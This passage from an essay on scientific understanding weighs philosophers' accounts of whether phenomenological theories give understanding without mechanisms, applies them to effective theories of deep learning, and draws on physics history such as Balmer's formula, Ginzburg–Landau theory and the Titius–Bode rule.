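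A similar argument applies to neural networks. Since rescaling a network's weights can leave every output unchanged, the test loss can't depend on the overall size of the weights alone. We can be certain of this without knowing what the loss does depend on.

Khalifa replies to cases like Lipton's that a good explanation would provide the same benefit and usually more. An explanation of free fall would indeed tell us more than Galileo's argument does. But this shows only that explanations are the better route to understanding, which Lipton could accept while still holding that there are others.

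### Theories that people can use

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), de Regt and Dieks look at how scientists work with theories and propose a general criterion for intelligibility, which depends on the context and can change over time. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* counts a theory as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. If the theory has several representations, such as a set of equations and a picture, only one of them needs to make this possible.

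The kinetic theory of gases meets the criterion. If we heat a gas in a sealed container, its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Anyone who pictures the flying molecules can see this without solving an equation. But De Regt argues, from a survey of nearly three centuries of physics, that visualizable models and mechanisms helped make theories intelligible in some periods and not in others, depending on the skills of the physicists who used them.

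His full criterion is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, is internally consistent and fits the observations. So he still requires an explanation, but he is liberal about what counts as one. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he accepts that a shadow's length can, in some contexts, explain the height of the flagpole. The review also objects that a just-so story, an account invented to fit the facts it is meant to explain, could apparently satisfy all these conditions.

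A small effective theory meets the criterion of intelligibility almost automatically. Anyone who can read the equation for Boyle's law can see its characteristic consequence, that squeezing a gas raises its pressure. But it would be just as easy to foresee the consequences of a formula that linked test loss to the day of the week, so the criterion doesn't separate good small theories from bad ones. Whether a formula gives understanding has to depend on how it relates to the network.

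### Whether a false model can help

In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, and that scientists can therefore use idealized or even fictional models to understand phenomena.

Catherine Elgin defends a similar conclusion for different reasons. The ideal gas model treats molecules as taking up no room and exerting no forces on one another at a distance. Physicists use it although they know that no such gas exists. Elgin calls such models felicitous falsehoods, and denies that they are defects that a better theory would have to remove. A paint sample shows the colour that a wall will have, and for Elgin the ideal gas similarly displays a feature that real gases share. She also appeals to history. Copernicus was wrong to think that the planets move in combinations of circles, but he surely understood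 their motions better than Ptolemy did. If understanding required truth, neither of them would have understood the planets at all.

Factivists, who think that understanding requires truth, reply that a scientist can use a false model without believing everything in it. A physicist who models gas molecules as points believes only that their size makes little difference when the gas is thin. This is true, since the molecules of ordinary air fill well under 1 per cent of the space. Strevens gives a similar account of the usual derivation of Boyle's law, which leaves out collisions between molecules. He takes the false assumption that molecules don't collide to be a convenient way of expressing the truth that their collisions don't matter to the law. A factivist can also say that Copernicus understood the planets better because more of his central claims were true, such as that the Earth goes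 round the Sun.

The factivist reply works well when somebody knows which truth the false assumption stands for, but less well for Boyle's picture of air particles as tiny springs at rest. That picture may have helped him think about air, but it was not shorthand for a known truth about which details are irrelevant. A factivist would credit him with understanding only through his true beliefs, which included the law and the fact that air resists compression. That seems right. If the springs had led Boyle to expect the pressure to stay the same when the gas was heated, he would have been misled, and a model's user can't tell where the model will mislead her until she knows which parts of it to trust.

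### Using an opaque network to understand the world

The same issues have come up in a machine learning debate about scientists who use a trained network to understand something else, such as diseases or storms.

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model need not be simple and transparent to help people understand, though many philosophers have thought it must be. She starts from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own kind around it to stay put. The model shows how a city could become segregated without institutional racism. It didn't show that any city had become segregated this way, because at first nobody had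 evidence that such preferences about neighbours drove people's real moves. Limited evidence came only years later.

Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. The more evidence there is that the causes or dependencies in a model also operate in its target, the more the model can help us understand the target. Knowing how someone programmed the checkerboard would add nothing to that understanding. Similarly, a climate scientist whose model computes factorials (such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) doesn't need to know which procedure the computer uses to compute them.

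She then compares three networks that she takes to be equally opaque:

- One predicts diseases from medical records, after training on the records of over 700,000 patients. It gives doctors hypotheses to test, but it did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, and Sullivan infers that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests and not the development of disease.
- Another recognizes skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that connects the appearance of a mole with cancer, so here the network can increase their understanding.
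- The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each man, it could tell which of two men described himself as gay 91 per cent of the time. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although they admitted that the network partly used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

Opacity is the same in all three cases but understanding differs, so Sullivan concludes that opacity is not what limits understanding. She applies the same reasoning to Strevens, who had criticized explanations in evolutionary biology that treat the history of individual species as a black box. She suggests that the problem is the lack of evidence about whether that history made a difference, rather than the black box itself.

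Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding. A scientist can treat the code that computes factorials as a black box and still know what a factorial is, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the function an image classifier computes. People have labelled only a minute fraction of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Without knowing which features the network uses, we can't rule out that it succeeds through a spurious correlation, so reducing link uncertainty requires some understanding of the model. Räz and Beisbart agree that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses or reveal connections, but they think explanatory understanding requires more.

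This seems right about many networks, and Sullivan's own diabetes example supports it. We need to know something about what the network tracks before we can say how it is linked to disease.

### What the strong sense requires

In his 2025 paper Beisbart spells out this stronger sense. He tries to avoid relying on any one theory of explanation, and lists conditions that most philosophers could accept:

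- The person has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the phenomenon, contains nothing irrelevant, and has some further feature such as a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern that unifies many phenomena.
- The explanation is correct, or at least fits the central observations.
- She accepts it.
- She can use it to draw inferences.
- She has good reason to accept it.

His main example is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to predict the weather, with almost no meteorology built in. We can write a network's prediction as an argument with two premises: today's temperatures and other inputs have certain values, and tomorrow's weather depends on them according to the function f that the network computes. The prediction follows from these premises, but the premise about f is not a known law and names no cause. If we knew more about the network, we might be able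 to break that premise down into laws or causes. Until we know more, we can't tell whether the network contains an explanation, so we can't accept that explanation or reason with it.

A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow step by step, but its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which also explain how other fluids behave. Beisbart contrasts this with a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They could recover the law only because they had built other parts of Newton's mechanics into the network, so Beisbart describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out".

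A forecaster who has run a neural network that forecasts the weather thousands of times may learn to anticipate its predictions. Beisbart grants her some objectual understanding, which is the grasp of how the parts or aspects of a subject are connected. These connections can be explanatory, logical or merely statistical. So someone can have objectual understanding of the weather without being able to explain a particular storm.

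### Knowing how to build a network

In *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, Kieval and Westerblad defend a kind of understanding that they think doesn't depend on explanation. People who build networks learn which designs suit which problems, and this gives them principled reasons for their choices even when they can't explain how the finished network works.

Their example is AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At one stage the network represents the distances between pairs of amino acids. These distances have to be consistent with each other. If A is 4 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A can't be 12 units from C. The designers therefore arranged the network's updates around groups of three amino acids, which pushes it towards distances that are possible in a real object. They also used a kind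 of layer that was good at finding connections between distant words in a text, because they knew amino acids far apart in the sequence can touch in the folded protein.

Kieval and Westerblad are surely right that this is a cognitive achievement and not luck, but it is less clear that it is independent of explanation. The designers knew why distances have to obey the triangle rule, and biologists could explain why distant amino acids tend to change together during evolution. But the designers could not explain how the trained network combined all this into accurate predictions. Their practical understanding used the explanations they had, but also went beyond them.

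### When the network is the target

With an effective theory of deep learning, the network is what people want to understand and the theory is the model. The problem of an opaque model largely disappears, because a theory with two or three variables contains no unknown function. Räz and Beisbart's objection about factorials doesn't apply to it either. The network may be opaque, as the atmosphere is, but that is a reason to build a model of it.

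Link uncertainty matters as much as before. Suppose a simple theory reproduces the test loss of many networks by treating the noise from small batches as random jostling. The theory then shows how the losses could arise, just as Schelling's checkerboard shows how segregation could arise. To show that the losses do arise this way, researchers need evidence that noise plays this role in real training. This evidence is easier to get than it was for Schelling, because researchers can retrain the same network with more noise and change nothing else, while nobody can resettle a city to test a theory.

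An effective theory can also still succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a laboratory has always trained its larger networks for longer, and fits a formula that predicts test loss from network size alone. The formula will work for the next network trained in the usual way, but it will fail for a large network trained only briefly, because some of the benefit that the laboratory ascribed to size came from training time. Beisbart points out that, in general, we can identify a cause by varying one factor only if the other causes stay fixed. We can usually make sure of this in a network, though often not in the climate or in medical records.

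Most of Beisbart's conditions are easier to meet here than in the weather example. The researcher with the η/B relation can state it, accept it for good reasons, and reason with it in her head. It is less clear whether she has an explanation. Beisbart says that we don't explain the distribution of people's heights by fitting a bell curve to it, and fitting a formula to past losses seems similar. A derived theory is closer to the weather simulation, since its premises include the gradient-descent rule that changes the weights. But a fitted formula may also provide an explanation, at least for some questions, if it still holds when researchers intervene on its variables, because it then carries information about causes. A formula that hasn't passed this test can still give them objectual understanding of how loss, batch size and learning rate vary together.

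Practical understanding is the easiest kind to apply to deep learning, since Kieval and Westerblad already describe it as a skill with networks. However, it can be shallow. An engineer who always doubles the learning rate along with the batch size may be like the chimpanzees who kept avoiding the trap after Povinelli had turned the tube over. Keeping their ratio fixed can't help once the learning rate is too high for training to settle. An engineer who knows roughly where the rule will stop working, and why, understands more than one who only follows it. An effective theory could provide that knowledge without describing what any neuron does.

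The table gives what each author would probably accept about a theory that predicts well but describes no mechanism inside the network.

| Author | What they would probably accept |
|---|---|
| Strevens | Understanding only if the theory provides a correct explanation, and what it leaves out makes no difference |
| Khalifa | Some understanding if the theory captures part of a correct explanation, and more as researchers learn the rest |
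| Lipton | Understanding without an explanation, if the theory gives knowledge of causes, necessity or unity |
| de Regt and Dieks | Understanding if researchers can foresee the theory's consequences and use it to build explanations that fit the data |
| Elgin | Understanding even from false assumptions, if they bring out a feature that networks really have |
| Sullivan | Understanding to the extent that evidence links the theory's dependencies to those in real networks |
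| Beisbart | Objectual understanding fairly easily, and explanatory understanding only if the theory contains a known explanation |
| Kieval and Westerblad | Practical understanding, if the theory helps people to build networks that work reliably |

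## What physics shows about theories that came before their causes

Nobody can yet say what deeper account, if any, will explain today's effective theories of deep learning. In physics, people used some formulas for years or decades before anyone found the causes behind them, so we can look back at what they understood and what they missed. Simon, Kunin and colleagues want a theory of deep learning that resembles physics, so it is worth checking how well this approach has served physicists.

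### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen glows in an electrical discharge, and a prism splits the glow into a few sharp lines. Anders Ångström had measured the wavelengths of four of them. In 1885 Johann Balmer, who taught at a girls' school in Basel and came to the subject late in life, noticed that all four were simple multiples of 364.56 nanometres. The multipliers were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. If we write the second as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32, the numerators are 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. The formula is therefore

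wavelength = 364.56 nm × m²/(m² − 4)

with m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. For the first line it gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.21 nanometres, which is what Ångström had measured. By Balmer's own reckoning, none of the four was off by more than one part in 40,000.

Setting m = 7 gives a fifth line at 396.97 nanometres. Balmer knew of no line there and suspected that the formula might not hold generally. A colleague then told him that astronomers and spectroscopists had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet, some of them in the light of white stars. The formula came close to all of them with no new constant. The measured wavelengths were slightly shorter than the formula gives, and a constant of 364.5 would fit them better, but it would put the first line at 656.1 nanometres.

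Balmer also guessed that the 4 in the denominator was one case of n², with n = 2, and that other whole numbers would give further series of lines. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008) credits him with predicting the series that Lyman, Paschen and others later found. That is a little generous, because Balmer used 364.56 for every series. This would put the first line for n = 3 at 364.56 × 16/7 = 833 nanometres, but the first line of Paschen's series is at about 1,875. His formula extrapolated very well along the series he had data for, but badly to the others. The constant has to grow in proportion to n², as it does in the more general formula that Janne Rydberg proposed in 1890. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013) points out that Rydberg's formula was still purely empirical.

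Experimenters could also do almost nothing with the formula. Nobody could set m to 7 in a particular atom, and Balmer could only suppose that the missing series would need new conditions of temperature and pressure. He didn't know whether other elements obeyed a similar formula. Physicists had expected spectral lines to behave like the harmonics of a vibrating string, and they couldn't think what kind of mechanism would produce these numbers.

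Bohr (1913) supplied one 28 years later. In his model an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and Planck's constant, together with the electron's mass and charge, fixes their size. In modern units the energy of the m-th orbit is −13.6/m² electronvolts. An electron that drops from orbit m to orbit 2 gives off the difference as light:

energy = 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/m²) electronvolts

For m = 3 this is 1.89 electronvolts. Dividing 1,240 by the energy gives the wavelength in nanometres, about 656. So Balmer's 4 is the square of 2, the number of the lower orbit, and his constant is 4 × 1,240/13.6, or about 365. Balmer had to get that constant from measurements of hydrogen's spectrum, while Bohr could calculate it from quantities measured independently of the spectrum, although with the values available in 1913 his result was accurate only to within about 6 per cent.

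The model also corrected a mistake that the formula had contributed to. In the 1890s Edward Pickering had found lines in the star Zeta Puppis that fit Balmer's formula if m could be a half-integer, such as 3.5. Because the formula described hydrogen's lines, he attributed these to hydrogen too. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced some of them in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. He couldn't produce them with hydrogen alone, but according to *Early Atomic Models* (2012), he still denied that they came from helium.

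Bohr attributed the lines to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which makes the energies four times as large, so a drop from orbit m to orbit 4 gives off 54.4 × (1/16 − 1/m²) electronvolts. That equals 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/(m/2)²), and m/2 is a half-integer whenever m is odd. Fowler objected that the measured wavelengths did not fit. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024) traces the mismatch to the ratio between the Rydberg constants for helium and hydrogen, which is not exactly 4. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, but it moves slightly as the electron circles it, and a heavy nucleus moves less than a light one. Correcting for this motion gives a ratio of 4.0016, which agrees with the measurements, and Fowler conceded.

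Bohr could also explain why laboratories had found only 12 of Balmer's lines when astronomers had found 33. The radius of an orbit grows as m². The 12th line needs atoms 196 times as wide as normal hydrogen, and the 33rd needs atoms 1,225 times as wide, which fit only in a very thin gas. Experimenters who wanted to see more lines now knew to use a thinner gas.

### The Ginzburg–Landau theory of superconductivity

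In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that mercury loses all electrical resistance at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Superconductors such as mercury also expel magnetic fields, up to a critical strength at which the superconductivity breaks down. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau published a theory of this behaviour that didn't describe what the electrons were doing.

They used an order parameter, which is a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and not on the other. Theirs was a complex number ψ that could vary from place to place, like a wave function in quantum mechanics. They wrote the energy of each small region of the metal as

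α|ψ|² + (β/2)|ψ|⁴ + (a cost for variation in ψ) + (the energy of the magnetic field)

The coefficient β is always positive. Above the critical temperature, α is also positive, so the energy is lowest when ψ is zero and the metal is normal. Below it, α is negative, and the energy is lowest when |ψ|² = −α/β. The magnetic field also enters the third term, multiplied by a charge e*, whose value the theory doesn't fix. The theory describes everything else about a material with one number, κ, which is essentially the distance a magnetic field penetrates into the superconductor divided by the distance over which ψ can change appreciably.

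*Type II Superconductors and the Vortex Lattice* (Abrikosov, 2003) describes the first tests, which used thin films. Abrikosov's friend Nikolay Zavaritskii evaporated metal onto glass and measured the critical field at different thicknesses. The theory fit his measurements perfectly and correctly predicted that superconductivity would end abruptly in thick films and gradually in thin ones. But Zavaritskii's boss complained that films made at room temperature probably consisted of tiny droplets. Zavaritskii then made films on glass as cold as liquid helium, where each atom sticks where it lands, and the theory's predictions failed for these new films.

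Abrikosov thought the theory was too beautiful to be wrong. Ginzburg and Landau had worked out its consequences only for small κ, because the known pure superconductors had small κ. They had set aside the case where κ exceeds 1/√2 (about 0.71), in which a boundary between superconducting and normal regions has negative energy. Abrikosov worked out that case, and his results fit the new films.

A theory with an adjustable number can often be made to fit a bad result, but a large κ also had consequences for solid pieces of metal. In 1953, Abrikosov derived that a magnetic field would enter such a metal through a regular lattice of vortices, each a thin line where ψ vanishes and around which current circulates. According to *The Vortex Lattice in Ginzburg-Landau Superconductors* (Brandt, 2008), Landau objected that electrodynamics had no such lines. Abrikosov published only in 1957, after Richard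 Feynman had described vortices in liquid helium. Experimenters detected the lattice with neutrons in 1964 and made it visible in 1967 with a microscopic decoration of the surface.

The theory had predicted a structure that nobody had seen and that Ginzburg and Landau had not considered when they wrote the equations. It also accounted for older data. In the 1930s several groups had found that a magnetic field enters superconducting alloys gradually, and they had attributed this to impure samples. Abrikosov compared his curves with the 1937 measurements of lead-thallium alloys by Lev Shubnikov's group and found a very good fit.

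Ginzburg-Landau theory also supported interventions. Experimenters could change a film's thickness, its temperature or the magnetic field around it and compare the result with the equations. Each vortex carries the same magnetic flux, Planck's constant divided by e*, so the average field determines the spacing between vortices. If e* is twice the electron's charge, the flux is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ tesla square metres. In a field of 0.1 tesla, each vortex occupies a square about 140 nanometres on a side, and cutting the field to a quarter doubles that distance.

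The theory could not explain why e* should be twice the electron's charge. Ginzburg (2003), in *On Superconductivity and Superfluidity*, recalled that he had expected e* to differ from the electron's charge e, but Landau saw no reason why it should. Their paper adopted Landau's view as a compromise. Ginzburg later estimated e* from measured fields and penetration depths and got a value between 2e and 3e. He had no answer when Landau objected that if e* were an adjustable property of the material, it would vary with temperature and composition, and so from place to place, which would make the equations mathematically inconsistent.

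In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the mechanism of superconductivity, known as BCS theory. Vibrations of the metal's atoms cause a weak attraction between electrons, which form pairs, and the pairs share a single quantum state. A pair has charge 2e in every superconductor, so Landau had been right that the charge was universal and Ginzburg had been right that it wasn't e. Ginzburg remembered with some disappointment that neither of them had thought to combine the two ideas.

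BCS theory also explained why superconductivity happens only at low temperatures. The critical temperature is roughly θe^(−1/λ), where θ reflects how fast the atoms vibrate and λ how strongly the electrons attract each other. With Ginzburg's typical values of 500 kelvin for θ and 1/3 for λ, this comes to 25 kelvin, and the best superconductor made before 1986 worked up to 23 or 24 kelvin. In the 1950 theory, each metal's critical temperature had to come from experiment.

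In 1959 Lev Gor'kov derived the phenomenological Ginzburg–Landau equations from BCS theory, for temperatures close to the critical one. *Developing BCS ideas in the former Soviet Union* (Gor'kov, 2011) summarizes the results. The derivation showed that e* equals 2e and made it possible to calculate κ. In very impure alloys, κ depends on properties of the normal metal and is inversely proportional to its electrical conductivity, so halving the conductivity doubles κ, other things being equal. Gor'kov also predicted that niobium could have a large κ even when pure. Users of the theory could now change κ on purpose instead of measuring it in each material.

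It is less clear whether the 1950 theory helped anyone find the mechanism. *Slippery Wave Functions V2.01* (2013) notes that the 1957 BCS paper cites no Soviet work, perhaps because of the politics of the time.

### Landau's theory of phase transitions

Ginzburg and Landau had applied a general theory that Landau published in 1937. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) traces that theory to a 1933 paper in which Landau tried and failed to explain superconductivity by spontaneous electric currents. He wrote the energy as a sum of even powers of the current. Felix Bloch then proved a theorem that ruled out such currents, but the method worked for other quantities.

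For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization M. Its direction shouldn't affect the energy, so only even powers can appear:

energy = a(T − Tc)M² + bM⁴

Here T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature at which the magnetization disappears, and a and b are positive constants. Below Tc the energy is lowest when M² = a(Tc − T)/2b, so M is proportional to the square root of the distance from Tc. If we warm the magnet from 1 per cent below Tc to 0.01 per cent below, that distance shrinks by a factor of 100 and M should shrink by a factor of 10.

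The exponent of 1/2 doesn't depend on a, b or anything else about the material, so the theory predicts the same value for every magnet, and that value is wrong for most of them. Physicists usually check it against the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. In three dimensions the model's exponent is about 0.326, so when the temperature gets 100 times closer to the critical point, M shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 10. Real fluids have nearly the same exponent. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim compared the densities of liquid and vapour in eight simple fluids and found that the difference vanished at the critical point with an exponent of about 1/3 in each.

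Experimenters could still use the theory to predict much of what would happen when they changed the temperature or applied a field. Schmalian mentions that it later succeeded with liquid crystals and complex magnets. But its users couldn't explain why the predicted exponent was wrong, or why such different substances shared the same measured value. Changing a and b didn't help, because the predicted exponent doesn't depend on them.

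The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed around 1971 from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's, provided the answer. To apply it to the Ising model, physicists can divide the grid into cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 arrows, replace each cube with one arrow that points the way most of its 27 arrows do, and calculate how strongly the new arrows influence one another. They then shrink the picture and repeat. Slightly below Tc, each round makes the system look further from Tc, because patches of disagreement 300 arrows wide become 100 arrows wide. Each round multiplies the distance from Tc by about 5.7 and the magnetization by about 1.77. For both to hold at every scale, the magnetization must be proportional to the distance raised to the power ln 1.77/ln 5.7, or about 0.33.

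Landau had in effect used one average magnetization for the whole sample. Near Tc there are fluctuations of every size, from a few atoms to much of the sample, and they affect each other too strongly to average out. Their effect on the exponent depends on the number of dimensions, d. Wilson and Michael Fisher found in 1972 that the exponent is approximately 1/2 − (4 − d)/6 when d is close to 4. So Landau's value of 1/2 is right in four dimensions, and the first correction lowers it to 1/3 in three.

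The same procedure explains universality, the agreement between systems that differ in their details. A different kind of grid or a different force between neighbours changes where the process starts, but most such differences shrink with each round. For three-dimensional systems of this type, the most persistent of them shrinks to about 40 per cent of its size each round, so only about 1 per cent remains after five rounds. The number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter survive. Landau got so much right because he had relied on that symmetry from the start.

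The Ginzburg–Landau theory averages in the same way, yet it works very well for ordinary superconductors, for a reason nobody could have known from its 1950 equations alone. Each electron pair in these metals is so large that it overlaps with a vast number of others, so their fluctuations mostly cancel out until the temperature is extremely close to Tc.

### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 Johann Titius noted a pattern in the distances of the planets from the Sun, and Johann Bode took it up in 1772. In astronomical units, where the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

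distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets the 0.4 alone. The rule is about 5 per cent out for Mars and Saturn and closer for the rest.

In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2 units, close to the 19.6 that the rule gives. The rule also gave a position at 2.8 units where no planet was known, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.77. *The complex planetary synchronization structure of the solar system* (2014) relates that after these two successes many people accepted the rule as a law of nature. But Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846, is at 30.1 units, while the rule gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 = 38.8. Pluto, found in 1930, is at 39.5 instead of 77.2. Since Pluto is close to the position the rule gives for Neptune, one could save the pattern by skipping Neptune, but if such exceptions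 were allowed, it would be hard to find a planet that refuted the rule.

The Titius-Bode rule supported no interventions, since nobody can move or remove a planet and see where the others settle. Its users couldn't explain why distances should double or where the constants 0.4 and 0.3 came from, and they still can't. *The Titius-Bode Law Revisited But Not Revived* (2008) describes the rule as close to a phenomenological law but without an explanation that most researchers accept, and rejects a claim to have confirmed it in another planetary system, citing serious mistakes in the analysis.

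Researchers disagree about whether the pattern needs explaining. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* reports that in 1969 Good compared the rule with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale and found the data 300 to 700 times more likely if the rule was real. Others compared it with the assumption that each gap is larger than the one before, and found the data about equally likely either way. The first comparison ignores that planets can't orbit very close together, and the second assumes part of the pattern in question. A fairer test is to generate random systems, throw out the unstable ones, and see how many of the rest obey some similar rule. *On Bode's law* reports that simulations in which planets need a certain amount of room do show such spacing. There may therefore be a good reason for the rough spacing of the planets but none for Bode's particular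 numbers.

### The successes that people remember

Some phenomenological models worked in physics before anyone knew the causes, but this does not show that such models will work in deep learning, because the ones that failed are mostly forgotten. Balmer's formula is in the textbooks because it worked. Before Balmer, many investigators looked for simple harmonic ratios among spectral lines, until Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate. Their formulas were also attempts to reproduce the data without knowing the cause, and hardly anyone now remembers them.

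Suppose physicists had proposed 100 phenomenological models, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed, and that we remember 18 of the successes and 4 of the failures. Judging from the models we remember, we would think that such models succeed 82 per cent of the time, when the true rate was 20 per cent. Nobody has a list of all the models physicists ever tried, so nobody knows how much the real record overstates the success rate.

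The same bias affects the opposite argument, that it is better to look for mechanisms. Schmalian's history is useful because he deliberately collected failures. Between 1911 and 1957 Einstein, Bohr, Bloch, Heisenberg, Born and Feynman all tried and failed to explain superconductivity from the behaviour of electrons. Einstein suggested that the current ran along closed chains of molecules, and proposed testing whether it could pass from one superconducting metal to another, which his theory ruled out. Kamerlingh Onnes tried it with lead and tin, and the current passed. In the same period, Schmalian counts as correct the phenomenological theories that Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir produced in 1934, Fritz and Heinz London in 1935, and Ginzburg and Landau in 1950.

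This is some evidence that phenomenological models can do better than guesses about mechanisms while a field lacks the right concepts. However, Schmalian was looking for failed microscopic theories, not failed phenomenological ones, and phenomenological theories had failures too. According to Ginzburg, the Londons' theory broke down in strong magnetic fields. Landau's 1933 theory was phenomenological in form, since it expressed the energy through one large-scale quantity, and it failed because he chose the wrong quantity.

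The history is more useful for showing what could have distinguished the good models from the bad ones at the time. Successful predictions weren't enough, since the Titius–Bode rule had two by 1801. But Balmer's formula matched four lines to one part in 40,000 with one adjustable constant, while the rule used two constants and still missed some of its original planets by 5 per cent. Anyone could also test the formula again on another tube of hydrogen, whereas astronomers had only one solar system. Zavaritskii's cold films were an even better test, because he changed the conditions on purpose and Abrikosov's repair then led to a new prediction.

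Deep learning researchers can run tests like Zavaritskii's on new networks, but they can't assume that networks resemble magnets, in which most details stop mattering at large scales. Physicists have had their greatest successes with systems that have this property, which is another reason the famous cases are not a fair sample.

### Whether the deeper theory takes over the explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether a successful effective theory still explains anything on its own once someone has derived it from a deeper theory. Much of the debate concerns particle physics. Castellani (2000) describes in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* how physicists have come to regard even the Standard Model, their best theory of the known particles, as the low-energy limit of something deeper.

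One argument that effective theories get their explanatory value from deeper theories starts with e*, a charge in the Ginzburg–Landau equations that neither Ginzburg nor Landau could account for. According to Europhysics News (2004), the equations acquired their definitive status only when Gor'kov derived them nine years later with a charge of 2e. His derivation also showed where they hold. Without a deeper theory, a coincidence can look like a real law, as the Titius–Bode rule did for 45 years after the discovery of Ceres. On this view, the Ginzburg–Landau equations were a successful summary but did not explain anything until Gor'kov derived them.

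The timing makes it hard to accept that Ginzburg-Landau theory's explanatory value came entirely from its derivation from BCS theory. *Coulomb Gases and Ginzburg-Landau Vortices* (2014) notes that mathematicians had only very recently made that derivation fully rigorous, after the theory had been effective for decades. If the explanatory value came from the derivation, we would have to decide whether it arrived with the first derivation in 1959 or with the rigorous one half a century later, although nothing about superconductors or vortices changed on either date.

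There are also materials for which an effective theory had no deeper theory to borrow from. Since 1986 physicists have known of superconductors that work at much higher temperatures than BCS theory led them to expect. In 2013 *Slippery Wave Functions V2.01* said that nobody yet knew how to do the equivalent of BCS for them. Abrikosov disagreed, and claimed to have explained most of the data on a BCS basis. Whether or not he was right, these materials have vortices, and the order parameter and a large κ explain why a magnetic field enters them in separate lines. A defender of borrowing can reply that physicists at least know that the electrons in these materials form pairs. But that falls well short of a mechanism, since it leaves open what holds the pairs together.

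Bohr first explained Balmer's formula by supposing that the electron in a hydrogen atom travels in a circle. Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's orbits in the 1920s, but the formula needed no change. It kept its value after physicists gave up Bohr's mechanism, which suggests that this value did not come entirely from the mechanism.

A more general argument for autonomy is that theories can't all get their explanatory value from deeper ones. BCS theory assumes electrons and atomic vibrations, and the theory of electrons is part of the Standard Model, which is itself probably an effective theory. If effective theories get their explanatory value only from deeper theories, and there is no final theory, then no theory explains anything. Someone who believes in a final theory can avoid this conclusion, but would still have to say that physicists haven't explained anything so far, since they haven't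 found that theory.

Some philosophers draw the stronger conclusion that effective theories count against reduction, the view that we can deduce higher-level theories from deeper ones. Jeremy Butterfield replies to several of them in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), including Batterman, whose work with Rice on minimal models relies on the same mathematics. Butterfield thinks the renormalization group makes possible a new kind of explanation, in which physicists explain a feature shared by a class of theories through the structure of the space that contains them, but he doesn't think this counts against reduction. He seems right, because physicists show that a magnet's details stop mattering by starting with those details and following them through the calculation.

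The two sides are easier to reconcile if we separate what makes a theory explanatory from what justifies trusting it. If the vortex spacing really depended on the field, then Abrikosov's theory already explained the spacing in 1957, even though no one had yet observed a vortex. Gor'kov's derivation gave physicists better grounds for believing the equations and answered questions about e* and κ that the equations had left open. A derivation can also show that part of a theory is wrong. The renormalization group confirmed Landau's idea that symmetry matters more than detail, but it showed that his explanation of how magnetization disappears had always been wrong for ordinary magnets.

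## Theories derived mathematically from the training equations

Gor'kov could derive the Ginzburg–Landau equations only because Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer had already explained how electrons behave in superconductors. Deep learning theorists already know the rule by which training changes every weight, so they can try to derive an effective theory without waiting for a discovery of that kind. But derivations in physics rely on simplifying conditions, and it isn't obvious that networks satisfy them.

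### Whether networks are simple in the way that physics is

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, explains these conditions by counting the numbers a theory needs. Suppose a system has 30 parts, and every possible group of parts interacts with its own strength. A theory would then need about a billion numbers (2³⁰), one for each group, and measuring them would take nearly every experiment anyone could do on the system. If the parts interact only in pairs (sparsity), 435 numbers are enough. If they also sit in a row and affect only their neighbours (locality), the count drops to 29, and if the strength is the same everywhere (translation invariance), it drops to one.

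The weights of a network mostly do not meet these conditions. In a standard layer, each neuron receives signals from every neuron in the previous layer, so no neuron has neighbours in a useful sense, and training gives each connection its own strength. Roberts's example is GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes. Someone with that file would have no better way to find out what the model would output than to run it.

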